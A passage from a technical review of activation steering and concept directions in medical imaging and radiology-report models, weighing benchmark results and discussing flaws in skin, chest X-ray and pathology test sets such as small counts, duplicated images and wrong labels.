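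The values are also absolute, so the table doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell. The researchers seem to have averaged the changes over the four artefacts before dropping the sign, because four non-negative values with a mean of 0.72 can't have two standard errors above 1.44, and the table lists 2.03. Removing one artefact must have raised accuracy on images without it, while removing another lowered it, and the two changes partly cancelled. An average close to zero can therefore hide larger changes for individual artefacts.

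Each interval is two standard errors across four artefacts. With so few values, a conventional 95% confidence interval would be about 1.6 times as wide. The intervals would then be 1.55 ± 3.6 for the SVM, 0.72 ± 3.2 for S&PTopK and 9.02 ± 10.6 for the difference of means, all of which include zero. Comparing the methods artefact by artefact could be more sensitive, but the paper reports only averages.

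The SVM and S&PTopK differ by 0.83 points, or about two to four images per artefact. The test set has 230 images without a ruler, 479 without gel bubbles, and numbers in between for the other two artefacts. The benchmark gives no reason to choose one method over the other for skin images.

The other backbones show a similar order, again with wide intervals:

| Method | CLIP: AUC | CLIP: damage | SigLIP: AUC | SigLIP: damage |
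|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.90 | 4.14 ± 3.63 | 0.89 | 1.67 ± 2.31 |
| Difference of means | 0.81 | 4.36 ± 8.19 | 0.82 | 7.70 ± 10.6 |
| S&PTopK | 0.74 | 1.95 ± 1.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 ± 1.34 |

All three backbones processed the same photographs, so their results are not independent repetitions. With CLIP, the SVM and the difference of means cause almost the same damage, and S&PTopK detects the artefacts much worse than the SVM does.

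The SAE methods may also have been at a disadvantage because Zaigrajew and colleagues trained the SAEs on three million captioned web images, not on skin images. The DINOv2 SAE reconstructed the skin images with an R² of about 0.7, compared with 0.80 for everyday photographs. An SAE trained on dermatoscope images might provide better features.

### Faces give a clearer answer

The face photographs reveal differences between some of the methods because they cover 39 attributes instead of four artefacts. The classification head distinguishes men from women. Removing an attribute's difference-of-means direction lowers the head's accuracy on faces without that attribute by 11 to 18 points, depending on the backbone, with intervals of at most 5.5 points. Removing the SVM direction lowers it by at most 0.32 points on average.

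This may be because 99.96% of the faces with a moustache in the training set are men. The average face with a moustache therefore differs from the average face without one in other features that distinguish men from women, so the difference of means for "moustache" is partly a direction for "man". Removing it also removes information the head relies on. An SVM can give less weight to those features if others separate the groups better. The ISIC trap set has the same problem because rulers are correlated with malignancy.

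This result seems to conflict with Pahde and colleagues' recommendation to use pattern-based directions for correcting shortcuts. However, they retrained the network, so the head could adjust to the correction, while here the head stays fixed. On this evidence, deleting a plain difference of means from a finished model is risky if the concept is strongly correlated with the diagnosis.

Methods with the same detection AUC can differ widely in collateral damage. On DINOv2, AurA and the difference of means both detect the facial attributes with an AUC of 0.83, and their highest similarities are also close (0.85 and 0.82). But AurA causes 0.62 points of collateral damage, while the difference of means causes 15.3.

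The faces are also a better test of whether concepts need a nonlinear detector. Zaigrajew and colleagues report no significant difference between the nonlinear classifiers and the SVM or logistic regression, on faces or on skin. On skin, their test could not have found a significant difference, because its lowest possible p-value with four artefacts is 0.125. On faces, however, three of the 12 comparisons in their table have p-values below 0.05. The linear and nonlinear detectors still have almost identical average AUCs on faces, about 0.88 to 0.91 depending on the backbone, so a nonlinear detector would help little in practice for these attributes.

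### An edit that does nothing does no damage

A random direction in a 768-dimensional space usually captures very little of h, so removing it would barely change the diagnosis and would cause almost no collateral damage. Low damage is desirable only if the edit also removes the artefact's effect.

On the bird photographs, ranking methods by collateral damage alone would favor directions that fail to detect their concepts. With DINOv2, PCA's directions for "land" and "water" detect the backgrounds at about chance level, with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.53, and cause 0.07 and 0.10 points of collateral damage. The SVM's directions detect the backgrounds much better, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.94, but cause 2.55 and 1.00 points of damage.

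Damage is the only steering measure available on ISIC, because the archive has no counterfactual pairs for computing steering disparity. S&PTopK's low damage may mean that it removes artefacts precisely, or that it removes little of them. With an AUC of 0.87, its direction is unlikely to be meaningless, but the AUC doesn't measure how much of the artefact's effect would remain after steering.

### Watermarks

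The watermark test used photographs from ten classes, including cats, huskies, goldfish and churches. The researchers trained the head on photographs marked with words that matched their class, to make it sensitive to the text. They then wrote "husky" across photographs of cats and "church" across photographs of goldfish. With CLIP, accuracy fell by 42 points on the cats and 24 points on the goldfish. DINOv2 was unaffected, probably because its training included no text.

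The table shows how well five methods detected each word with CLIP, and how much of the lost accuracy was still missing after removal.

| Method | AUC, "husky" | Disparity, cats | AUC, "church" | Disparity, goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| AurA | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Difference of means | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Linear SVM | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
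| S&PTopK | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

The SVM detected "husky" almost perfectly, but removing the direction it found restored only 17% of the accuracy lost on cats. Removing LAT's direction restored all of the lost accuracy, even though LAT was by far the worst of these detectors.

AUC fails as a guide partly because it is near its maximum for most methods, so it can't be used to distinguish them. More fundamentally, a direction that detects well can be the wrong one for an edit, as in the two-entry example of rulers and brightness, so removing it can leave part of the watermark behind. With exact pairs, the difference of means is the average change that the watermark causes in h, which makes it more suitable for the edit.

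S&PTopK caused no collateral damage in these tests, but it restored less than half of the lost accuracy. The second reading of its skin results, that it removes little, is therefore plausible.

LAT's success is harder to explain. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that perfect steering doesn't require good separation. But steering disparity measures only accuracy, which an edit could restore by lowering the head's "husky" output, even if much of the watermark remained in h. Measuring the distance between the edited representation and that of the clean photograph would show whether this happened.

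LAT also depends on how the images are paired. When the watermarked and clean images were different photographs, its disparity rose from zero to 1.3 on cats and 3.6 on goldfish, so the edit did more harm than good. On skin images, where LAT had to use random pairs, its AUC was 0.63 and its collateral damage was 9.96 points on DINOv2.

The samples are also small here, with 50 test photographs per class. The drops correspond to 21 cats and 12 goldfish with CLIP, but only 8 and 6 with SigLIP, where a single photograph changes the disparity by at least 0.12. PCA did well with CLIP (disparities of 0.18 and 0.13) but poorly with SigLIP (3.6 and 2.6).

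### Noise, blur and unusual backgrounds

The gap between detection and correction was even wider for noise and blur. The SVM distinguished noisy or blurred photographs from clean ones with an AUC of 1.00 on every backbone, and most other methods did almost as well. The lowest disparity was 0.70, for PCA on noisy photographs with CLIP, so every method left at least 70% of the lost accuracy unrecovered. On blurred photographs with CLIP, every method lowered accuracy.

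Zaigrajew and colleagues say PCA achieves the best possible steering on these photographs, but a disparity of 0.70 does not support that, and with DINOv2 PCA's disparity on noisy photographs was 2.3. A likely explanation for the general failure is that noise and blur destroy detail in the picture. The backbone can encode that an image is blurred, but removing the blur concept from h can't restore an edge that was missing from the input. Some artefacts in medical images, such as a ruler beside a mole, leave the lesion visible, but a patient moving during a scan may blur the structure the doctor needs to see.

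The animal photographs contain a natural shortcut, because each species appears against its usual background in the training set and an unusual one in the test set. The researchers removed all the background directions from CLIP's representations and trained a new head on the result. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points with SVM directions, whose detection AUC was 1.00, and by 2.4 points with AurA directions, whose AUC was 0.97. It fell by 1.8 points with LAT. The method with perfect detection again did not bring the largest gain, but the paper gives no intervals for these changes, so the gap between AurA and the SVM may be due to chance.

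Researchers could run a similar removal test on skin images. Pahde and colleagues' timestamped ISIC 2019 images have clean originals and real diagnoses, so researchers could use them to compute the steering disparity for all 16 methods. The simulated pairs in OASIS, which have more realistic rulers and hairs, could provide a further check.

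## Can directions steer report writing and image synthesis?

Steering can change what a model writes in a radiology report or draws in a medical image, but it usually changes other things as well. In chest X-ray reports, editing one feature altered unrelated findings more often than the intended one. Image generators gave better control over large or widespread changes. Of the three image studies described here that steer with directions, only the one on pathology slides had clinicians judge the results.

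A classifier head uses h once to produce one answer. A report-writing model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and researchers usually add the vector at every token. Most current image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many steps, and researchers can edit the activations at each step. The edits accumulate, so the strength α needs careful tuning.

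Success is also harder to measure, because a report or a picture has no single right answer. Researchers have to rely on a clinician, a second model or a formula that compares texts.

### Editing one feature in MAIRA-2

MAIRA-2 is a Microsoft model that drafts the findings section of chest X-ray reports. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) trained an SAE with 16,384 features on activations from MAIRA-2's middle layer.

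GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, named each feature by describing the pattern in 50 text excerpts, about half of which activated the feature. It then used the description to predict whether the feature would be active on up to 200 new excerpts. These predictions had an F1 score above 0.75 for only 288 features (1.8%) and below 0.5, the level of random guessing, for 7,500 (46%). A score of 0.75 is itself modest, because predicting "active" every time would give 0.67 on a balanced set. GPT-4o was also given no X-rays, so a feature named "presence of atelectasis" may respond to the word rather than to the collapsed lung.

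The researchers steered with 67 features, most of them chosen for their high scores to find the best case. For 7,906 X-rays, they added the feature's decoder column, multiplied by 10, at every token of the prompt and the report. GPT-4o then compared each steered report with the unsteered version and separately scored how much the intended concept and the rest of the report had changed.

Each feature changed only the intended concept in at most 11.3% of reports. The "pleural effusion" feature changed both the intended concept and something else in 27.4% of reports. For rib fractures and scoliosis, more than half of the reports contained unrelated changes, and almost none contained the intended change. Across all features, about 35% of reports did not change.

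These figures somewhat understate how well the directions control the reports. Adding the "pleural effusion" direction should change nothing if a report already describes fluid around both lungs, and removing it should change nothing if there is no fluid. It would be fairer to score only the reports that could have changed.

A more serious problem is that an edit could count as a success even when it removed an important finding. The 11.3% is for a feature representing clear lungs. In one example, the original report described a new opacity that raised concern about pneumonia, and the steered report described the lungs as clear. GPT-4o gave this edit full marks for the intended change and recorded no side effects. The edit met the study's definition of success, but a doctor reading the steered report would not learn of the possible pneumonia.

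Another edit removed comparisons with earlier scans. It also changed the description of the heart's outline from "unchanged" to "unremarkable", which could be false, because an enlarged heart can be unchanged since an earlier scan. GPT-4o again recorded no side effects.

Comparisons with earlier scans may still be a better target for steering than findings. If the model received no earlier scan, any comparison is invented, so nobody has to reread the X-ray to know that it should be removed. In *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a direction for invented comparisons in a model called BiomedGPT. They made it perpendicular to directions that carry clinical content, and report that steering with it reduced invented comparisons without the usual loss of clinical accuracy.

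### Boosting some features and suppressing others

In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) worked with three chest X-ray models: RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne. They chose features by their effect on errors rather than by their names.

1. In each of four layers, they selected about 500 SAE features whose activation differed most between reports with many errors and reports with few.
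2. They switched off one feature at a time, generated 100 reports and counted the errors. If errors fell, the feature went on a "suppress" list, and if errors rose, it went on a "boost" list.
3. When the model wrote new reports, they set the suppressed features to zero, doubled the boosted ones, and added α times the resulting change to h.

The third step leaves the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged. In the earlier example, the ruler feature (0.6, 0.8) had an activation of 2 and the pigment feature (1, 0) had an activation of 1, which gives a reconstruction of (2.2, 1.6). Setting the ruler activation to 0 and doubling the pigment activation gives (2, 0), a change of (−0.2, −1.6). If the true h is (2.3, 1.6) and α is 0.2, adding α times this change to h gives (2.26, 1.28), which still includes the 0.1 that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

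The researchers tuned α and the number of features for each model on 200 validation reports. The best α was 0.2 for RadVLM and 0.5 for the other two models, and higher values made the reports incoherent. Finding the features for RadVLM took about 27 hours of GPU time, compared with about 350 hours to improve the same model with reinforcement learning.

The table gives scores out of 100 before and after steering. GREEN uses a language model to count errors against the radiologist's report, RadGraph compares clinical terms and the relations between them, and CheXbert compares 14 labels. The composite also includes a measure of general text similarity.

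| Model and test set | GREEN | RadGraph | CheXbert | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadVLM, MIMIC-CXR | 27.7 → 28.8 | 18.6 → 21.0 | 47.7 → 50.3 | 31.5 → 33.2 |
| LLaVA-Rad, MIMIC-CXR | 28.5 → 31.4 | 16.8 → 19.4 | 53.3 → 52.6 | 33.3 → 35.7 |
| CheXOne, MIMIC-CXR | 22.3 → 24.9 | 18.9 → 20.2 | 35.5 → 38.7 | 25.0 → 29.2 |
| RadVLM, IU-Xray | 49.7 → 53.6 | 24.7 → 28.9 | 49.2 → 47.0 | 46.5 → 49.0 |

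The largest reported gain, 17% in CheXOne's composite, is probably an error. The published formula and component scores give 26.6 for the unsteered model instead of 25.0, which makes the gain about 10%.

The researchers also tested the edit on IU-Xray, a separate collection from Indiana University, using the same features and settings without further tuning. GREEN and RadGraph scores improved again, which is good evidence that the edit is not specific to the MIMIC-CXR reports.

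### A better score with more invented findings

RadVLM's steered reports contained more invented findings, although the method was meant to reduce them. The table gives the number of errors before and after steering.

| Type of error | MIMIC-CXR | IU-Xray |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | 5,305 → 6,417 | 2,140 → 2,363 |
| Missing finding | 7,888 → 7,234 | 6,498 → 5,648 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 → 1,208 | 203 → 279 |
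| Wrong severity | 881 → 953 | 310 → 245 |
| All types, including comparisons | 15,379 → 16,014 | 9,565 → 8,852 |

On MIMIC-CXR, the total number of errors rose by 635, yet the GREEN score improved. The formula explains why:

GREEN = M / (M + number of errors)

M is the number of findings that match the radiologist's report. A report with two matches and six errors scores 2/8 = 0.25. If steering recovers one missing finding and adds two false ones, the report has three matches and seven errors, and its score rises to 3/10 = 0.30. On MIMIC-CXR, steering added about 1.7 false findings for every missing one it recovered.

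Although Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, they argue that the reports became more complete and that the added findings were mostly repetition and stock phrases. They point out that the other metrics improved too, but those metrics also compare text with the radiologist's report, and CheXbert fell in two of the four tests. Some "false" findings may be real ones that the radiologist left out. But in one IU-Xray case, the unsteered report was correct and the steered one wrongly reported fluid around the lung and a partial lung collapse. Radiologists did not grade the added findings, so we can't tell whether the steered reports would be better for patients.

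### Are the helpful features shared?

The researchers conclude that the three models share their helpful features, but that each has its own features for invented findings. SAE features have no common numbering across models, so the researchers compared their effects. They took the top 100 features on each list in each layer and calculated their average effect on false findings, missing findings, wrong locations and wrong severity. The cosine similarity of these four-number profiles between models was 0.91 to 0.95 for boosted features, but as low as 0.25 for suppressed ones. The overlap in which error type each feature affected most was 65–75% for boosted features and 41–58% for suppressed ones.

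Similar profiles do not show that the models share features. In RadVLM's layer 24, switching off almost any screened feature (494 of 500) increased false findings. Any disruption may cause a model to make more mistakes, which would give boosted features a similar profile in every model. The difference in overlap is also less certain than the paper claims, because the RadVLM and CheXOne confidence intervals for boosted features (0.56–0.94) and suppressed features (0.45–0.71) overlap.

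The advice to repeat the screening before copying a suppress list from one model to another is still sensible. Screening on more than 100 reports would also help, since the listed effects are often small. One suppressed feature accounted for nine wrong locations per 100 reports, and the most extreme of 500 such counts could be partly due to chance.

### Endoscopy images that differ in one finding

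Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MedSteer*, steer a diffusion model to produce pairs of endoscopy images, such as one with a polyp and one without. They fine-tuned the model on Kvasir, a set of 8,000 images. At each layer and step, they average the activations for the prompt "polyp" and for a prompt without it, and take the difference of means as v. They then generate two images from the same prompt and the same random noise, steering only one of them:

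h′ = h − α · max(v·h, 0) · v

Because of the maximum, the formula changes only the parts of the picture with a positive score along v. For those parts, setting α = 1 gives projection removal, which changed the class in only 3.8% of images, compared with 80% at α = 2.5 and 70% at α = 3. At α = 2.5, a score of 2 becomes −3, so the method pushes the picture towards the opposite of "polyp" instead of just removing the concept. Removal alone may fail because the researchers edit only some of the layers, and the prompt still guides the others towards a polyp.

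The class changed in 92.5% of images for inflammation of the bowel and 95% for inflammation of the oesophagus. A classifier with an AUC of 0.98 judged the images, and an image counted as changed if the classifier no longer assigned it to the original class. An image that resembled no real tissue could therefore count as changed. The paper reports no check by a clinician.

Pham and colleagues measured differences between the paired images outside the polyp, although they state that everything except the chosen concept stays identical "by construction". The structural similarity there was 0.895, where 1 means identical, and the typical difference corresponds to about 18 brightness levels out of 255. The shared noise guarantees only the same starting point, and every later step builds on the edited one. Two existing editing methods had lower similarities, 0.851 and 0.822.

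The most relevant test for artefacts concerns blue dye, which doctors use when they lift a polyp before cutting it out. Kvasir has no undyed version of these images. After steering, the classifier still detected dye in 25% of images, compared with 80% and 90% for the other methods. The direction may also represent the polyp's raised shape, because the two prompts were "dyed lifted polyps" and "polyps". The researchers say that the prompts differ only in dye, and that the direction therefore affects only the dye.

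The researchers also used the pairs to train polyp detectors. With 20 real images per class, a vision transformer reached an AUC of 0.894 on HyperKvasir. Adding 1,000 synthetic images made from ordinary prompts raised it to 0.908, and adding 1,000 from steered pairs raised it to 0.976. The same generator made both synthetic sets, so the gap between the two results is good evidence that pairing helps. The comparison with 20 real images is less fair, because the generator had been trained on thousands. HyperKvasir also extends Kvasir, so even after the researchers removed duplicates, the test images did not come from a new hospital.

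### A larger or smaller heart

In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) edited real chest X-rays with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. They trained a linear classifier on 250 images labelled with an enlarged heart and 250 without, and took a direction from it. Adding this direction to the compressed image before reconstruction enlarged the heart, and subtracting it shrank the heart.

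They measured the overlap between the area of the picture that changed and boxes around the finding, where 1 is a perfect overlap. Latent Shift, an earlier method, follows a diagnostic classifier's gradient instead of a concept direction.

| Finding | Concept direction | Latent Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.363 | 0.286 |
| Mass | 0.064 | 0.141 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.050 | 0.143 |
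| Atelectasis | 0.039 | 0.096 |
| Nodule | 0.0004 | 0.009 |

The concept direction worked better only for the heart, when the researchers averaged several directions from the NIH image set. With directions from CheXpert, the overlap was 0.219. The heart is large and always in about the same place, whereas a nodule can be anywhere in the lung and the autoencoder may not reconstruct it. Even an overlap of 0.363 means that much of the change lay outside the box, or that much of the box did not change.

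The researchers tested stability by comparing directions from different batches and datasets. They published figures for atelectasis, not for the heart. Single directions from NIH and CheXpert had an average cosine similarity of 0.10. Averaging several directions from each dataset raised it to 0.41, an angle of about 66 degrees. Maksudov and colleagues call the directions stable because random vectors had a cosine similarity near zero. That comparison shows that the two datasets share some signal, but directions 66 degrees apart could produce quite different edits.

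The study describes itself as preliminary and reports no review by clinicians. Its edits follow the classifier's weights, which can point in a different direction from the concept, so a difference of means would be worth trying instead.

### Turning normal tissue into tumour

A pathology slide is too large for an image generator to draw in one pass, and signs of cancer can be spread across all of it. Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE*, edit such slides one small tile at a time:

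1. They train an SAE with 12,288 features on 141 million tiles and find the feature most associated with the target class, such as "tumour".
2. They average the full SAE codes of the ten tiles that activate this feature most. The result, p, is a prototype of the target tissue.
3. For the tiles to which the slide classifier gives most weight, they replace the code z with 0.1z + 0.9p. They decode it and mix one part of the result with nine parts of the tile's original representation.
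4. A diffusion model draws new tiles from these representations, using neighbouring tissue as context, and the classifier then assesses the edited slide.

The researchers tested nine changes on 134 slides. For colon tissue, editing about 6% of the tiles raised the predicted probability of a tumour to nearly 1. Changing the prediction for head and neck cancers from HPV-negative to HPV-positive required editing half of the tiles.

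Steering with a single SAE feature often produced unrelated changes or visible flaws, and steering with the prototype looked better. But a prototype includes everything its ten tiles have in common, which could include the staining or the organ, so the changed prediction does not prove that the classifier responds to gland shape. The edits were also large. With 48 of a region's 64 tiles selected, the average colour value changed by 49 out of 255.

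Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases, two pathologists to a case, without knowing which method had produced each image. In 55 of 60 assessments, they rated the *SCALE* image as more plausible than those from both alternatives. In 58 of 60, they found the edited image closer to the target class than the original was. The comparison does not support Qin and colleagues' conclusion that pathologists accept the images as realistic. One alternative was single-feature steering and the other left visible seams between tiles, so a *SCALE* image could be rated more plausible than both without looking real.

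*Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) used a more informative check, although its method doesn't involve concept directions. A radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated 70 generated and 30 real healthy mammograms without knowing which were which, and often gave both kinds middling scores for realism. Without the real images, the researchers might have blamed the generator for flaws that were already in the source images.

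### Could generated pairs replace missing test images?

Generated image pairs could provide the clean skin images that *SWORDBENCH* needed to measure steering disparity but did not have. The dye experiment comes closest to producing such pairs, but a quarter of its steered images still showed dye and would have to be left out of a test set.

Evaluators also have to check that the edit changed nothing else. Average similarity over all pixels is a weak test, because an edit could erase a microaneurysm and barely affect the average. Scoring other clinical signs before and after the edit would be more sensitive. *Mask-Guided Attention Regulation for Anatomically Consistent Counterfactual CXR Synthesis* (2026) uses organ outlines to help keep the anatomy of chest X-rays fixed. *Imagining Alternatives* (2025) found a trade-off in brain scans between following the requested change closely and preserving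 the patient's anatomy.

The correct diagnosis is harder to establish, because a polyp that exists only in a generated image has no biopsy result. If removing the dye also smooths the polyp's surface, a classifier that changes its answer may be right to do so. Editing real images with known diagnoses would help, but the generator must first reconstruct each image, which introduces errors. In *SCALE*, the SAE, image generator and classifier also depend on the same backbone, so if the backbone doesn't represent a sign, test images from the generator are unlikely to reveal the omission.

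A small set of real pairs would be the most convincing check. A skin clinic could photograph 100 moles with and without a ruler, and researchers could generate a ruler-free version of each ruler photograph. If the generated versions had similar representations to the real ruler-free photographs and received the same diagnoses, researchers could reasonably use the generator on archive photographs of the same kind.

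## What faults in the test sets weaken the results?

Small counts and missing image pairs weaken the results on skin images most, because researchers can't fix either by reanalysing the same photographs. Wrong labels are a bigger problem for chest X-rays, since most of their labels come from written reports. Duplicates are widespread, but researchers can delete them after some checking if they accept a smaller test set.

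### Too few images where they matter

The test part of the ISIC trap set has 350 images with dark corners, but only ten of them show a malignant lesion. In the training part, dark corners are associated with malignancy, so a head trained there may treat a dark corner as a sign of cancer. Removing the dark-corner direction could then make the head miss melanomas that it used to catch, and only these ten images can be used to check for that. The test part has 13 images of malignant lesions with rulers and none with ink, gel borders or patches.

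If the head recognises nine of the ten melanomas after the edit, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 60% to 98%. With 90 out of 100, it would run from 83% to 94%. Comparing the diagnoses before and after the edit doesn't help much. If five diagnoses changed from right to wrong and none changed the other way, a sign test would give p = 0.06, so six of the ten would have to change before the loss became statistically significant.

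The shortage is easy to miss in the detection score for the full test set. If the AUC for dark corners is 0.90 on all 772 test images, its 95% interval is about ±0.02. Within the malignant lesions alone, the comparison is between ten images and about 144, and the interval grows to about ±0.13. Only this second comparison separates dark corners from malignancy, because all of its images have the same diagnosis.

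Large test sets can also carry less information when many images come from the same patient. Cassidy, Kendrick and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the ISIC image datasets*, counted 690 patients behind the 10,982 test images of ISIC 2020, or about 16 images each. If the errors on two images of the same patient have a correlation of only 0.1, the set carries as much information as about 4,400 independent images. Researchers can allow for this by resampling patients instead of images when they compute a confidence interval. This widens the interval and requires patient identifiers.

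The most direct way to fix small counts is to label more images. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) labelled 10,250 skin images, half of them melanomas, and put 4,124 images with dark corners into its test set. None of its training images has a dark corner, so extracting or scoring a direction requires splitting the images differently.

### Test images that overlap with training images

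Zaigrajew and colleagues avoided the trap set's validation images because all of them are also training images.

The validation images could have been misleading. Suppose h has 768 entries of independent noise and the concept has no effect on h. The difference of means then consists entirely of chance differences between the two groups, and those differences reappear if the researcher tests on the same images.

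| Images per group | AUC on the images used to find v | AUC on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | above 0.999 | 0.50 |
| 500 | about 0.89 | 0.50 |

Partial overlap also inflates the AUC. With 500 images per group, this meaningless direction would have an AUC of about 0.66 if 36% of the test images were copies of the examples. The inflation is usually smaller with a real representation because its entries are correlated.

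The benchmark may still contain a leak. Zaigrajew and colleagues write that they chose the classifier heads by validation performance, and they describe no exception for the skin images. If they used this method for the skin images too, they favoured heads that closely fit the training images, including their artefacts.

The yearly ISIC releases also share images. Cassidy and colleagues deleted 14,310 of the 71,372 training files from 2016 to 2020 because the same picture appeared elsewhere. These included 826 of the 900 files from 2016. Only five of the 35 well-cited papers they surveyed mentioned removing duplicates. The official page for the 2020 set now provides a list of 425 duplicates (ISIC, 2020).

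The trap set's images come from a different series, the ISIC challenges on outlining lesions. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh, 2024) reports that earlier work by the same team found 706 images shared by the training sets of all three challenges from 2016 to 2018. That is more than a quarter of the trap set's 2,594 photographs, so many of them will already be in the training data of a head trained on the 2016 or 2017 images.

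Deleting identical files still leaves different photographs of the same mole. The 10,015 images in HAM10000, a large part of ISIC 2019, show only 7,470 lesions. DermaMNIST, a popular miniature version, ignored this when dividing the images, and 641 lesions ended up in both training and test. Abhishek and colleagues moved all images of such lesions into the training part and also built a version with separate test images. These are the accuracies of one network, ResNet-18, on images 28 pixels wide:

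| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original, with shared lesions | 73.5% |
| After moving shared lesions to training | 82.5% |
| Separate ISIC 2018 test images | 67.6% |

Accuracy rose by nine points after the leak was removed, though one would expect it to fall. The repair enlarged the training set, but it also removed from the test set every lesion that had photographs in both sets. Doctors may photograph difficult lesions more often, so the remaining test images were probably easier. The scores before and after the repair are therefore not directly comparable, and the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the leak.

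Removing test images that overlap with the training data can shrink a test set by about half. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) found that 569 of the 1,600 test images in a public collection of brain MRI scans were close copies of training images. After it removed these and the images from patients who appeared in training, 773 test images remained.

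Finding the copies takes care because medical scans resemble one another. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) found that a perceptual hash (a short code that summarises how a picture looks) with a common setting flagged 93% of a chest X-ray test set as leaked. Comparing the pixels directly was more reliable. On a brain tumour collection, that method flagged 460 test images at a correlation threshold of 0.98 and still flagged 432 at 0.995, which suggests that most were true copies.

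In pathology, slides from different patients can also come from the same laboratory. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the training and test parts of one benchmark, WSI-Bench, share 83.1% of their cases. Separating the patients would still leave the same staining and scanners in both parts, so a direction for a tumour type could score well even if it partly represented the laboratory. Many pathology benchmarks and the large public training sets draw on the same American archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas. The audit concludes that only slides from other laboratories would solve this, and those still have to be collected.

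### Wrong labels

Wrong labels lower the score of even a perfect detector. Suppose 100 chest X-rays carry the label "fluid around the lung" but 20 of them show none, and another 100 carry the label "no fluid" but ten of them show some. A perfect detector scores every X-ray with fluid above every X-ray without it. If we compare one image from each group:

- In 72% of pairs (0.8 × 0.9), both labels are right and the detector agrees with them.
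- In 26% of pairs (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), both images have fluid or neither does, so the detector agrees with the labels half the time.
- In 2% of pairs (0.2 × 0.1), both labels are wrong and the detector disagrees with them.

The measured AUC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. More generally, if a is the share of wrong labels in the first group and b the share in the second,

measured AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5)(1 − a − b)

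With the same error rates, a measured AUC of 0.80 would correspond to a true one of about 0.93.

The formula assumes that label errors are unrelated to the detector's score. Radiologists probably leave out faint findings more often than obvious ones, and a detector may miss the same faint findings. The label and the detector would then be wrong on the same images, and the AUC would be too high.

The large chest sets appear to have substantial label error rates. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two experts checked the labels of 120 images from CheXpert. One disagreed with 61 labels and the other with 60. At least one of them disagreed on 70 images, and both did on 51. On 120 images from MIMIC-CXR, they disagreed with 58 and 49 labels. Many errors arose when the program turned the report into a label, for instance by misreading a negation.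 These rates can't go straight into the formula, because an expert who disagrees with a label may replace one finding with another rather than just change a yes to a no.

*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) separates what the image shows from what the report mentions. In one set of 650 cases, two people who read the images marked fluid around the lung in 122 and 114 cases, and in 136 after they resolved their disagreements. Two people who read only the reports marked it in 92 and 93. If all 92 were among those 136, a detector that agreed perfectly with the resolved image labels would get an AUC of about 0.96 against the report labels. This loss is small, but it could reverse the order of two methods whose AUCs differ by 0.02.

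For skin images, the harder problem is that dermatologists disagree about the signs. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If two doctors each see a sign in half the images, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 75% of the images. In *Exploring Small-Diameter Melanomas*, six dermatologists judged the same images as a colleague with over 20 years of experience. For an atypical pigment network, none of the six reached a kappa above 0.60 with that colleague, and one was at 0.20 or below.

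Artefact labels are more consistent than labels for signs such as a pigment network. *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (2022) reports an average kappa above 0.70 for labels of hair, frames, rulers and other artefacts, with the highest agreement on rulers. Ruler directions may therefore score higher than pigment network directions partly because their labels are better. Better labels could also explain some of the gap between signs and artefacts in Nicolson and colleagues' melanoma network.

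Having several experts label each image reduces the problem but requires many more readings. For *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, 20 experts each labelled 62 images, with five experts per image, so it took 1,240 readings to label 248 images, which had to cover 31 features. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022) had five dermatologists read 200 images, and they note that most earlier studies of agreement used fewer than 50.

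For chest X-rays, *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) compared mined labels with expert readings of 2,160 studies and then built its training set from the expert readings. It covered three findings and left out X-rays from portable machines. It would take less work to have an expert check 100 images from each group, estimate a and b from those checks, and correct the AUC with the formula. The correction would be rough, because 20 errors in 100 images could mean a true error rate from 13% to 29%.

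### Concepts that come with the diagnosis

If rulers usually appear beside melanomas, a melanoma detector will appear to detect rulers. By our calculation, a direction that responded perfectly to malignancy and not at all to rulers would have an AUC for "ruler" of about 0.67 on the training part of the trap set and about 0.2 on the test part, where the association is reversed.

The link between visible blood vessels and malignancy is not reversed, so a direction for malignancy alone would still have an AUC of about 0.59 for visible blood vessels on the test part.

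The usual remedy is to balance the example images, using equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions both with and without a ruler, so that the difference of means no longer includes the diagnosis. Only about 70 malignant training images lack a ruler, so four equal groups would use about 280 of the 1,822 images. Giving the rare images more weight would allow all the images to be used, but those 70 would then have a large influence on v.

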